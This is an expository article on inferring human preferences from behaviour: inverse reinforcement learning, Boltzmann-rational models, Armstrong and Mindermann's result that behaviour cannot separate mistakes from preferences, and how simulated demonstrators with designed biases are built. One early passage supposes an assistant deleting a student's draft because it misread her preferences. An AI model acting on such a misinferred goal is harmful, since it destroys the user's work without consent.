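# Training preference learners on simulated demonstrators with designed flaws

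## What it means to infer preferences from behavior

A preference learner is a program that infers what a person wants from what that person does or chooses. Researchers build such programs because people can rarely write down everything they care about in a task in a form a machine can use. For example, nobody has a ready formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg. But behavior can be misleading evidence of what people want, because people act on false beliefs, give in to temptation and plan badly. To study this problem, some researchers build artificial agents with preferences and flaws chosen in advance, then train or test learners on those agents.

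*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty of inferring preferences from behavior. A graduate student expects a paper to take two weeks, starts writing a month before the deadline, and still misses it. What should a program that watched this conclude about what the student wants?

Suppose a student stays up late writing a paper and still misses the deadline. A learner that treats every act as a step toward something the student wanted must conclude that the student likes losing sleep and being late. Most people would blame the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own work to go faster than it does. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimated how long their own tasks would take, but not how long other people's would. If that explains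 the lateness, the student wanted to finish on time and misjudged the work. A learner might instead suspect hyperbolic discounting, which means giving immediate rewards far more weight than later ones. It could then infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing for their own sake. Shah and colleagues point out that a helpful assistant might then delete the draft so that the student can have the pleasure of writing it again.

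The record of what the student did is the same in each case. The readings differ over which parts of it were mistakes.

### A small world with rewards in it

Researchers state the problem exactly using the Markov decision process, a standard model of choice over time. Its parts are easiest to see on a grid. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses a grid with a rug in it. The version here is smaller, with two rows and five columns. A person in the top left corner is heading for a table in the top right corner. A rug covers the second and third squares of the top row.

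The *state* is the square the person is on. An *act* is a move to a neighboring square. The *transition* rule gives the probability of each next state after an act. Every move works in this grid, but in the grids that Shah and colleagues use, a move sometimes fails and sends the agent sideways. The *reward function* gives each state or act a number for how much the person wants it. A *policy* is a rule for which act to take in each state, or for the probability of taking each act. Most versions add a discount factor, which shrinks rewards further in the future, but a walk this short doesn't need one.

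Suppose every step costs 1 and reaching the table is worth 10. Someone who doesn't care about the rug has only those numbers to think about. Someone who dislikes treading on it also loses 2 for each rug square. The best totals then depend on the first move:

| | Right first, over the rug | Down first, around the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to the rug | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| Dislikes treading on the rug | 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 | 10 − 6 = 4 |

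A person who plans perfectly goes right in one case and down in the other, so even a single move gives information about the reward function.

### The planner

A reward function alone doesn't produce any behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the missing piece a *planner*: a function that takes in a reward function and gives out a policy. They write this as

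p(R) = π

where R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy. All of the person's good sense sits in p, and so do all the biases. Shah and colleagues write the planner as D(w, r), with a separate place for w, the world in which the person plans, because the same person should plan in much the same way across similar worlds.

In these terms, the late student has a reward function that favors a finished paper and a planner that relies on a wrong estimate of two weeks. In the rug world, someone with the same kind of flaw might not mind the rug but wrongly believe that a cupboard blocks the top row. That person goes down, and so does a perfect planner who dislikes the rug. These two different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same first move, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone can never determine which pair is the true one.

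Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, distinguish a forward model, which predicts behavior from beliefs and desires, from an inverse model, which infers beliefs and desires from behavior. People constantly make inverse inferences about each other using a few observations and a great deal of background knowledge, but a learning program has only the background knowledge that someone gives it.

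Researchers also usually assume that the planner is fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is one exception. It studies a demonstrator (the person or simulated agent whose behavior the preference learner observes) who is still learning, and notes that earlier work on imperfect demonstrators held their policy fixed over time.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its usual assumption

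Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds a good policy by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behavior. Copying the behavior would be simpler, but a copied policy gives little guidance in situations the demonstrator never met, whereas a program can use a reward function to plan for them. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application of IRL. Researchers fitted a reward function for route preferences, with 360 million parameters, to 110 million Google Maps trips. Using it made the recommended routes 16 to 24 percent better by the project's measure of quality.

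Working backward from π to R requires some p. The early methods assumed that the demonstrator was optimal and looked for a reward function under which the observed behavior beat every alternative. Real demonstrations are noisy, though, and one slip can rule out the true reward function altogether. Most later work therefore assumes that the demonstrator is *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that better acts are more likely and errors are random:

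P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking act a in state s and acting optimally from then on. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each probability is the expression divided by its sum over all the available acts. β sets how strongly the choice follows the reward. In the rug world, the person who is indifferent to the rug gains 2 by going right. When β is 0, that person picks at random and goes right half the time. They go right 73 percent of the time when β is 0.5, 88 percent when it is 1, and more than 99.9 percent when it is 5. As β grows without limit, the formula approaches perfect planning.

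This formula has respectable arguments behind it besides convenience. Jeon and colleagues derive it for someone whose choices are, on average, within some margin of the best. Among all the ways such a person might choose, the Boltzmann formula adds the least further structure, and a wider margin means a lower β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another derivation, from agents who must spend energy to find the best option, but holds that inferring human values accurately will require richer models of limited rationality.

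The randomness can be interpreted in different ways, and the choice has consequences even though the data may look identical. Rawat and Rust explain that economists who fit nearly the same equations attribute the randomness to things the person can see and the observer can't. On this account, someone who takes a longer route had a good reason for it. Bayesian IRL, an early probabilistic version of the method, treats the randomness as error.

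β also has a practical snag. It multiplies the rewards, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability where it was. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), estimating β takes a calibration reward function, some case in which the researcher already knows what the person wants. Getting it wrong in the flattering direction is costly: *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β does particular harm to the inferred reward. The same paper found that a β learned from data can approximate many systematic biases well enough to improve the inference.

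That favors the simple model, but its formula limits what it can explain. For any β above zero, the best act is the most probable one. Random error can therefore account for occasional mistakes, but not for a mistake that someone makes nearly every time, as with the planning fallacy. Shah and colleagues note that assuming noisy rationality gives no way to tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

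### From an act to a degree of belief

Many learners report a probability for each candidate reward function instead of a single answer. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe this as inverting a decision process, and the tool for it is Bayes' rule:

P(R | act) = P(act | R) · P(R) / P(act)

P(R) is the *prior*, the probability of the reward function before the learner observes anything. The planner supplies P(act | R), the *likelihood*, which is the probability that someone with that reward function would act this way. P(R | act) is the *posterior*, the probability of the reward function after the learner observes the act. P(act) only scales the posteriors so that they add up to 1.

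Suppose the learner starts out 80 percent sure that the person in the rug world doesn't care about the rug, and assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The person goes down. Someone indifferent to the rug would do that 12 percent of the time, and someone who dislikes it 88 percent of the time. Multiplying by the priors gives about 0.095 and 0.176, so the probability of dislike rises from 20 percent to 65 percent. If the person makes the same first move on two more walks, that probability reaches 99 percent.

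Now suppose this was the person with the imaginary cupboard. The arithmetic is the same, so the learner is 99 percent sure of something false. More data makes the error worse, because the learner treats each further walk as evidence of a dislike that doesn't exist. With a lower β, the learner would still grow more confident in the false conclusion, but more slowly.

Armstrong and Mindermann locate the gap in the likelihood. How probable a policy is, given a reward function, depends on how the person plans, so the learner has to add up over planners:

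P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The left-hand side has no definite value without P(p), which assigns a probability to each planner. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality with a fixed β in effect gives one planner a probability of 1 and all the others, including the one with the cupboard, a probability of 0.

### Comparisons in place of demonstrations

Much of the preference learning behind today's language models uses ratings and comparisons instead of watching people act. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a network called a *reward model* learns to score answers as the raters would. The usual method, described in detail in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), uses the Bradley-Terry model: P(i preferred to j) = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the scores of the two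 answers. Only the gap between the scores matters, and a gap of 2 means that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer 88 percent of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, which raises the score of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Bradley-Terry is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1, so it gives the same 88 percent as in the rug world and makes the same assumption about errors. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, observe that a fixed β treats raters' errors as uniform noise, although cognitive biases distort human judgments systematically.

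### Why researchers simulate the demonstrators

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, explain why researchers can't measure how much such errors matter by recruiting people with different flaws and testing a learner on each. An experimenter can't assign flaws to people, who already have a mixture of them, some not yet discovered. The experimenter also can't check the learner's answer, because nobody has direct access to a person's true reward function. Asking people what they want doesn't solve this, because the experimenter then has to decide which biases shaped their reports and won't be able to detect a mistake from the results.

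A simulated demonstrator removes both obstacles. The researcher writes the reward function, picks the flaw, runs the planner and records what it does. The learner receives only the behavior, and the researcher can compare its inference with the true answer. Shah and colleagues started with simulation partly because it yields far more data than anyone could collect from volunteers. They also acknowledge a limitation: their results come from simple simulated problems, not from real people. As of August 2026, Rawat and Rust still found relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people who reason within limits, or on distinguishing an inability to optimize from an irrational belief.

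Simulated agents can be used to train a preference learner as well as to test one. Ho and Griffiths describe an experiment in which Rabinowitz and colleagues trained networks on the behavior of many synthetic agents with different goals and perceptual abilities. The networks had no built-in assumption of rationality, so their predictions about agents were learned entirely from that population. In a preference learner trained this way, whoever designs the agents sets P(p), the prior over kinds of planner.

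Suppose a designer trains two learners on different populations of simulated students. In the first population, most students misjudge how long work takes, and in the second, most plan well and like working at night. Both learners then see the same late paper. What will each infer about the student who wrote it, given the flaws the designer chose to simulate?

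## Why behavior alone cannot separate a mistake from a preference

The two learners may well draw different conclusions about the late paper, and watching the student for longer won't resolve the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann show this by giving a learner the best evidence behavior could supply. The learner gets a model of how the world works and the demonstrator's whole policy, so it can already predict every act in every state. It only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

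In a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano set nearly the same task. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asks for any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Even this version seemed to him far from solved. Better prediction doesn't help, because a perfect model of the person also predicts their mistakes, and a program that relied on it could only imitate the person. To do better than the person, the program also needs an account of which acts were mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair". A simple account of error is roughly right for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that a simple account would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

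### Every policy fits every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair (p, R) of a planner and a reward function *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π, and that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward function.

Knowing the whole policy π rules out no reward function, because one possible planner returns π for every reward function. It rules out only the planners that could never produce π, because any planner that can produce π does so, by definition, for at least one reward function.

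The planner in that proof is one of three that Armstrong and Mindermann use to build what they call *degenerate* pairs. The first move in the rug world, right or down, is enough to show all three. In this example, the person doesn't mind the rug, so going right is really worth 6 and going down 4, but they go down because of the imaginary cupboard. Each row below gives a different explanation of that move.

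| Explanation | Value of right | Value of down | How the planner chooses | Was going down a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | 6 | 4 | Best route around a cupboard that isn't there | Yes |
| Indifferent planner, no rewards | 0 | 0 | Goes down whatever the rewards are | No |
| Greedy planner, reward for whatever the person did | 0 | 1 | Highest immediate reward | No |
| Anti-greedy planner, the same reward negated | 0 | −1 | Lowest immediate reward | Yes |
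| Reversed pair | −6 | −4 | Flips the sign of every reward, then plans like the true planner | No |

In symbols, the three degenerate pairs are (p_π, 0), (p_g, R_π) and (−p_g, −R_π). The reward R_π is 1 for the action that the policy π picks in each state and 0 for every other action. The planner −p negates any reward before planning, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). The reversed pair (−p, −R) therefore produces the same policy as (p, R), because the two minus signs cancel.

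Every row predicts the move perfectly, but the rows differ on whether it was a mistake. Applied to the person's whole life, the indifferent and greedy planners imply that the person has never made a mistake, while the anti-greedy planner implies that everything the person has done was a mistake. An assistant that maximized R_π would copy the person, and one that maximized −R_π would avoid whatever the person does. An assistant given no rewards at all would have no reason to prefer any action.

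Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example, in which both explanations are plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have inferred from the cards that Bob probably can't beat her. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but each explains her call when paired with a sensible way of reasoning. Inspecting the procedure in Alice's head might show which explanation is right, but only to someone who already knew what each part of it represented.

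### What a wrong choice can cost

An assistant that can't tell which reward function is the true one might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well under all of them. To show that none exists, Armstrong and Mindermann use *regret*, the reward that a policy gives up compared with the best policy:

Reg(π, R)(s) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)

V^π_R(s) is the total reward that policy π can expect from state s under R, and V*_R(s) is the total for the best policy. For any policy π that the assistant might follow,

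max_R Reg(π, R)(s) ≥ ½ · max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)(s)

There is always some reward function under which the assistant's regret is at least half the largest regret any policy can have under any reward function.

Suppose the assistant can go right or down, and either right is worth 1 and down 0, or the reverse. If it goes right with probability q, its regret is 1 − q in the first case and q in the second. These add up to 1, so the larger is at least ½. The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that receive a distorted reward signal. Its proof also pairs each reward function with its mirror image, so that whatever a policy gains under one it loses under the other. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) derives the same bound of ½ for sets of reward functions that include such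 mirror images.

The bound covers only the worst case. If there is good reason to think the mirror image very unlikely, the learner's expected loss is much lower. Everitt and colleagues didn't find their result surprising, since allowing every possible distortion removes any connection between the signal and the true reward.

### Why more environments don't help

IRL also has a much older and better-known ambiguity, which researchers know how to reduce. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) divide it into two kinds. *Representational* ambiguity arises because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to all of them, doesn't change what the agent does. *Experimental* ambiguity arises because one environment gives the agent too few chances to reveal what it wants.

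Their example of experimental ambiguity is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a little value on a square y along the way. It would walk the same path in either case. Moving the walls separates the two explanations. In one new maze, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y instead.

Amin and Singh also show how quickly an experimenter who can design any environment can learn what each state is worth to an agent. The experimenter first has the agent choose between pairs of states, which halves the candidates for the best state each time, and finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble between the best and worst states. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent switches its choice, which shows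 what that state is worth. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and an error of 1 percent, about 21 experiments are enough. The experimenter learns much less from a single environment. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, where the best square was worth 10, the best single-maze method was still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

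Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, reach a similar conclusion about demonstrators who choose with Boltzmann-style randomness of a known strength. In a single environment, many reward functions fit even a perfectly known policy, because one number per state can be chosen freely. Observing the same demonstrator under two discount factors, or in environments that differ enough, determines the reward function up to an added constant.

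All of this work takes the planner as given. Amin and Singh assume an optimal agent, and Cao and colleagues assume a particular noisy one. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is about the planner itself, and new environments can't be relied on to remove it. Suppose the experimenter removes the rug. A perfect planner who disliked the rug now goes right, while the person who imagines a cupboard still goes down. This separates those two explanations, but the reversed pair still fits the behavior, because −p(−R) equals p(R) in every room. The indifferent planner also still fits, with a longer list of what to do where.

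Shah and colleagues make the same point about a learner that assumes one fixed planner across many tasks. If the demonstrator is optimal for a reward function r, the learner can still conclude that the demonstrator is minimizing −r, and optimizing −r would produce the outcome the demonstrator would like least. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related theorem about users who misperceive their rewards in a fixed way and so act exactly like unbiased users in a different environment.

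### Why simpler explanations don't help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually choose the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule doesn't rule out an indifferent planner with a long list of instructions, even though such a planner doesn't look simple.

They measure complexity as *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of something. Their argument has three steps.

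1. Take the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R), including the true one. Adding an instruction to apply p to R turns it into a program for the policy. Describing the policy therefore takes hardly more code than describing the simplest pair.
2. Take that program for the policy and add a few lines: "return this policy for every reward function", or "give 1 to the act this policy picks and 0 to the rest". The result is a degenerate pair.
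3. A degenerate pair is therefore longer than the simplest compatible pair by at most some constant c, which is the cost of those few additions.

The reversed pair needs even less. Anyone with a program for (p, R) can insert two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the pair most people would accept as the true one is more complex than the degenerate pairs, because it has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An indifferent planner needs no information about which part of the price was bias. But this step is a conjecture, and the need to record biases doesn't prove it. A human policy is itself enormously complicated, and the shortest program for it might work by way of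 the person's real desires and flaws. The policy would then need the same information as the true pair, so the true pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones.

The argument also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could invent a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. They restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the conversions above never add more than c, and admit that nobody has a settled definition of a reasonable language. The size of c also matters more than the phrase "about as simple" suggests. Under the standard prior based on program length, each additional bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so two minus signs that add ten bits would put the reversed pair at odds of about 1 to 1,000. NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published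 the paper, has made reviewers' reports public. One reviewer asked for upper limits on such constants in the submitted version, and thought that the regret bound added little to the work of Everitt and colleagues and that the result about simplicity was the real contribution.

If the true pair were ten bits shorter than the reversed pair, that advantage would come from the language and not from the person. Control engineers often write planning problems as minimizing a cost, and in a language with that routine built in, the reversed pair could easily be the shorter one. No later observation would correct the odds, because both pairs predict the same acts.

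Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. If the measure counts running time as well as length, the indifferent planner is still simple, since it only has to run the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a planner can be indifferent in some states and greedy in the others, which allows the complexity to be split between planner and reward function in any proportion.

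### What the learner has to assume

Rohin Shah writes, in his introduction to Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, that machine learning cannot learn a person's biases and rewards together "without more assumptions." Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. In another post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong defines them as assumptions that can distinguish between two pairs (p, R) and (p′, R′) that generate the same policy. One example is "When people say they regret something, they mean it." Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no set of facts about what is can establish what ought to be. People often agree when they judge each other's motives. On Armstrong and Mindermann's account, they can do so because they already share normative assumptions, which they didn't get from observation.

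The assumptions can be weaker than full rationality. The theorems apply to a learner that assumes nothing about the planner, or nothing beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann see many possible assumptions between simplicity alone, which is too weak, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, which is too strong. Shah and colleagues try two of these, that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the rewards in some tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) examines which reward functions a learner can recover when it is told in advance how far the demonstrators may fall short of the best policy.

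A limit of that kind easily rules out the anti-greedy planner, but it is harder to set for explanations closer to the truth. The person who imagined the cupboard gave up 2 (6 minus 4) by going down. If the declared limit is 1, the learner must reject the true explanation and conclude that the person dislikes the rug. If the limit is 2 or more, both explanations remain and the learner needs something else to choose between them.

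Armstrong and Mindermann found that the likelihood P(π | R) can't be calculated without P(p), a probability for each planner. In the rug world, someone who doesn't mind the rug never goes down if they plan perfectly and always goes down if they imagine the cupboard. The probability that they go down is therefore the proportion of people who imagine the cupboard. Without that proportion, we can't apply Bayes' rule.

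Suppose, as before, that the learner starts out 80 percent sure that the person doesn't mind the rug, and that nobody makes random errors. If 1 person in 100 imagines a cupboard, seeing this person go down raises the learner's probability of a dislike to 96 percent. If 1 in 4 does, the probability is 50 percent. If half do, it is only 33 percent, and the learner will probably attribute the detour to a false belief. Repeating the walk doesn't change these probabilities, because people who dislike the rug and people who imagine a cupboard both go down every time.

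Even learners that seem to do without P(p) have had it set for them. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as myopic, which few of their users would knowingly assume about people. Using a population of simulated demonstrators makes the choice explicit. A designer who gives the false belief to 25 of every 100 simulated walkers, regardless of how they feel about the rug, sets P(p) for that belief to 0.25. Counting real walkers on the same route can't confirm that figure, because the count includes everyone who goes down for any reason. Removing the rug would give a better estimate, but only if the designer had already decided to exclude the reversed pair from the population.

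## How demonstrators with known flaws are built

A designer who wants 25 of every 100 simulated walkers to believe in a cupboard that doesn't exist has to write that belief into a planner. Designers usually start with a planner that makes no mistakes and change one part of it. Chan and colleagues start with *value iteration*, a standard method for calculating the total reward an agent can expect from each state.

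### Value iteration

Value iteration gives every state a starting value of 0 and then improves the values in repeated sweeps. Each sweep applies the *Bellman update* to every state:

V_new(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V_old(s′)]

The part in square brackets is the reward for an action plus the value of the state it leads to, multiplied by the discount factor γ. The sum averages over the states s′ that the action might lead to, and the max picks the best action.

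For the person in the rug world who doesn't mind the rug, with no discounting, the first sweep gives the two squares next to the table a value of 9, which is 10 for arriving minus 1 for the step. Every other square is worth −1, because one sweep accounts for only one step. After the second sweep, the squares two steps away are worth 8. The top left corner reaches its true value of 6 on the fourth sweep, and no values change after the fifth. The person then takes the action with the highest value in each square, and so goes right.

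A flawed demonstrator runs the same procedure with one part altered. The alteration affects only its planning, so if an agent overestimates how often its moves succeed, they still fail as often as any other agent's.

### A catalogue of flaws

Each of Chan and colleagues' flaws has a dial that sets its strength:

| Flaw | Change to the update | Low end of the dial | High end of the dial | No flaw at |
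|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy choice | max becomes an average weighted by exp(β · value) | β = 0: acts at random | β → ∞: always takes the best act | β → ∞ |
| Illusion of control | P becomes Pⁿ, rescaled to add up to 1 | n → 0: thinks all possible outcomes equally likely | n → ∞: thinks the likeliest outcome certain | n = 1 |
| Pessimism and optimism | P becomes P · exp(ω · (r + γV)), rescaled | ω → −∞: expects the worst outcome | ω → ∞: expects the best outcome | ω = 0 |
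| Loss aversion | r becomes ln(1 + r) for gains and −c · ln(1 − r) for losses | c → 0: ignores losses | c → ∞: cares mainly about avoiding losses | No setting |
| Extremal | r + γV becomes the larger of r and (1 − α)r + αV | α → 0: seeks immediate reward | α → 1: seeks the highest single reward | No setting |
| Myopia, low discount factor | γ becomes smaller | γ → 0: seeks immediate reward | γ at its normal value: plans perfectly | Normal γ |
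| Myopia, short horizon | Updates stop after h sweeps | h = 1: seeks immediate reward | h → ∞: plans perfectly | h → ∞ |
| Hyperbolic discounting | r + γV becomes (r + V) / (1 + kV) | k → 0: doesn't discount | k → ∞: gives almost no value to anything it must wait for | k = 0 |

The noisy agent differs slightly from the Boltzmann-rational person described earlier because its Q-values account for its own future errors instead of assuming perfect choices from the next step onward. If a square offers two actions worth 6 and 4, and β is 1, the agent will take the worse action 12 percent of the time, so it values the square at 5.76 instead of 6.

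The illusion of control and optimism both distort the transition probabilities. In one of Chan and colleagues' test worlds, a small grid of ice and holes, a move works 80 percent of the time and otherwise sends the agent sideways. An agent with the illusion of control at n = 2 believes that its moves work 97 percent of the time. If success is worth 2 and a slip 0, an optimist with ω = 1 also puts success at 97 percent, while a pessimist with ω = −1 puts it at 35 percent. The two flaws have opposite effects when the good outcome is unlikely. Offered a lottery ticket with a 1 percent chance of winning, the agent with the illusion of control becomes even surer that it will lose, while the optimist overestimates its chances.

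Loss aversion distorts the rewards. Each step toward the table is a small loss until the last one, which brings a net gain of 9. With c = 2, the three losing steps count for about −4.2 and the arrival for only 2.3, so the agent values the walk at −1.9. If staying put had a reward of 0, the agent would not go to the table, although going would gain it 6. Setting c to 1 doesn't produce a perfect planner, because the logarithm still shrinks large rewards more than small ones.

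The extremal agent represents *duration neglect*, people's tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and ignore how long it lasted. With α = 1, the agent prefers a single reward of 5 to three rewards of 4.

The two kinds of myopia can produce different behavior. With a horizon of three steps, the agent in the rug world doesn't count the table, which is four steps away, so it rates going right and going down as equally bad. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 still counts the table, at a small fraction of its value. It values going right at −0.6 and going down at −1.7, so it goes right and takes the shorter route, as a perfect planner would.

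### Changing one's mind

Hyperbolic discounting needs more explanation, because it can make an agent abandon its own plan. Evans and colleagues multiply a reward that is d steps away by

1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply the agent discounts. An agent with k = 0 values the future as much as the present, and one with a very large k cares only about what it can have at once. The discount is steep over the first few steps and then flattens out. This fits a familiar pattern in human choices: someone may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

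Imagine a road with a donut shop four steps away and a cafe two steps beyond it. The agent values the cafe at 10 and the donut at 6, and k is 1. For comparison, the last two columns show an agent that discounts exponentially, multiplying by 0.9 for each step of delay:

| Position | Cafe, hyperbolic | Donut, hyperbolic | Cafe, exponential | Donut, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10/7 = 1.43 | 6/5 = 1.20 | 5.31 | 3.94 |
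| Two steps from the donut shop | 10/5 = 2.00 | 6/3 = 2.00 | 6.56 | 4.86 |
| Donut shop door | 10/3 = 3.33 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 8.10 | 6.00 |

The hyperbolic agent sets out for the cafe, becomes indifferent two steps from the donut shop, and goes in when it reaches the door. The exponential agent values the cafe at 1.35 times the donut throughout, so its preference never changes. A more impatient exponential agent, with a discount factor of 0.7, also keeps the same preference throughout, but for the donut. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates a result from the 1950s that exponential discounting is the only kind that rules out such reversals in every situation.

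The hyperbolic formula in Chan and colleagues' catalogue doesn't produce this reversal. It adapts a formula by Alexander and Brown that computes each state's value from the next one. As Zarr, Alexander and Brown (2014) explain in *Discounting of reward sequences*, the original divides kV by the size of the expected reward, and with that division a single reward R at delay d is worth R / (1 + kd). Chan and colleagues' version leaves the division out. A single reward then follows a different rule:

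1/V = 1/R + kd

Each step toward the shops takes k off the right-hand side for both the cafe and the donut, so whichever ranks higher at the start stays higher. With k = 1, the cafe is worth 0.16 at the start and the donut 0.24, so the agent heads for the donut. A designer who used this formula to simulate temptation would get an impatient agent whose preference between two single rewards never changes.

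Some evidence also supports Evans and colleagues' approach of discounting each reward separately and adding the results. Zarr and colleagues asked 25 people, most of them students, to make hypothetical choices between an immediate sum and a series of delayed payments. Separate discounting generally fitted their choices better than the step-by-step formula, even when that formula included the division.

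### Naive and sophisticated agents

The discount formula gives the present value of each reward, but a planner also needs to predict what it will do later. Evans and colleagues build two kinds of agent that differ only in that prediction. Both work out the value of an act a in state s, at delay d, as

EU(s, d, a) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + the expected value of EU(s′, d + 1, a′)

Here U is the undiscounted reward and a′ is the agent's prediction of its next action. The *naive* agent predicts a′ using delay d + 1, as if its later self would still measure delays from today. The *sophisticated* agent predicts a′ using delay 0, which is the delay it will actually use when it makes that choice. In Evans and colleagues' program, the two agents differ by one argument in one function call.

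At the start of the road to the cafe, the naive agent wrongly predicts that it will walk past the donut shop. The sophisticated agent knows that it would stop there, so it values the road at only 1.20, the value of the donut. If a back street reaches the cafe in seven steps without passing the shop, the cafe is worth 10/8 = 1.25 by that route, and the sophisticated agent takes it. If the back street takes eight steps, the cafe is worth only 1.11, and the agent walks to the donut shop knowing that it will eat a donut.

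The sophisticated agent has the same flaw as the naive agent, steep discounting, but takes extra steps to guard against it. An observer who saw only the detour might conclude that the agent prefers back streets.

Skalse and Abate define a third type, the *resolute* agent, which keeps to the preferences it had at the start and walks past the donut shop to the cafe. With exponential discounting, all three types behave like a perfect planner. They also found that when two later acts tie, a sophisticated agent's present choice can depend on which one it expects to take, so one reward function can produce several sophisticated agents that value the same acts differently. The designer therefore needs a rule for breaking ties, and Skalse and Abate have the agent choose among the tied acts with equal probability.

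Evans and colleagues also give each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later. A designer can make a donut's first reward positive and its second negative, which makes the donut more tempting to an agent that discounts future rewards steeply. The paths these agents take can show that they prefer the restaurant they visit less often.

### False beliefs

The illusion of control is a false belief about the effects of actions. Evans and colleagues also build agents with false beliefs about which state the world is in. Such an agent has a probability distribution p(s) over the possible states, averages over it when planning, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation.

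In their restaurant world, a noodle shop may be closed without the agent knowing. An agent that is 90 percent sure the shop is open may walk there, see that it is closed and continue to the cafe. Researchers adjust this flaw by changing the probability that the agent initially gives to the true state. At 1, the agent knows the truth. At 0, nothing it sees can correct it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability, and anything multiplied by 0 is 0. The person with the imaginary cupboard is at or near 0.

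Other researchers have changed parts of the planner that Chan and colleagues did not. *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026) treats each bias as a function that modifies one component of a person's model of the situation, and models confirmation bias as a change in how the person takes in observations. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulates a driver with an adjustable tendency to ignore patches of ice. Zhu, Katt and Kaski, in *More than Irrational*, model people with limited mental capacities who act optimally on biased beliefs.

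### Several flaws in one agent

Most of these changes affect different parts of the planner, so a designer can make several at once. Evans and colleagues define an agent by five items: its beliefs p(s), its rewards U, its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), its discount rate k and a setting for random error. The same agent can therefore believe that the noodle shop is open, fail to foresee its weakness for donuts and sometimes take a wrong turn.

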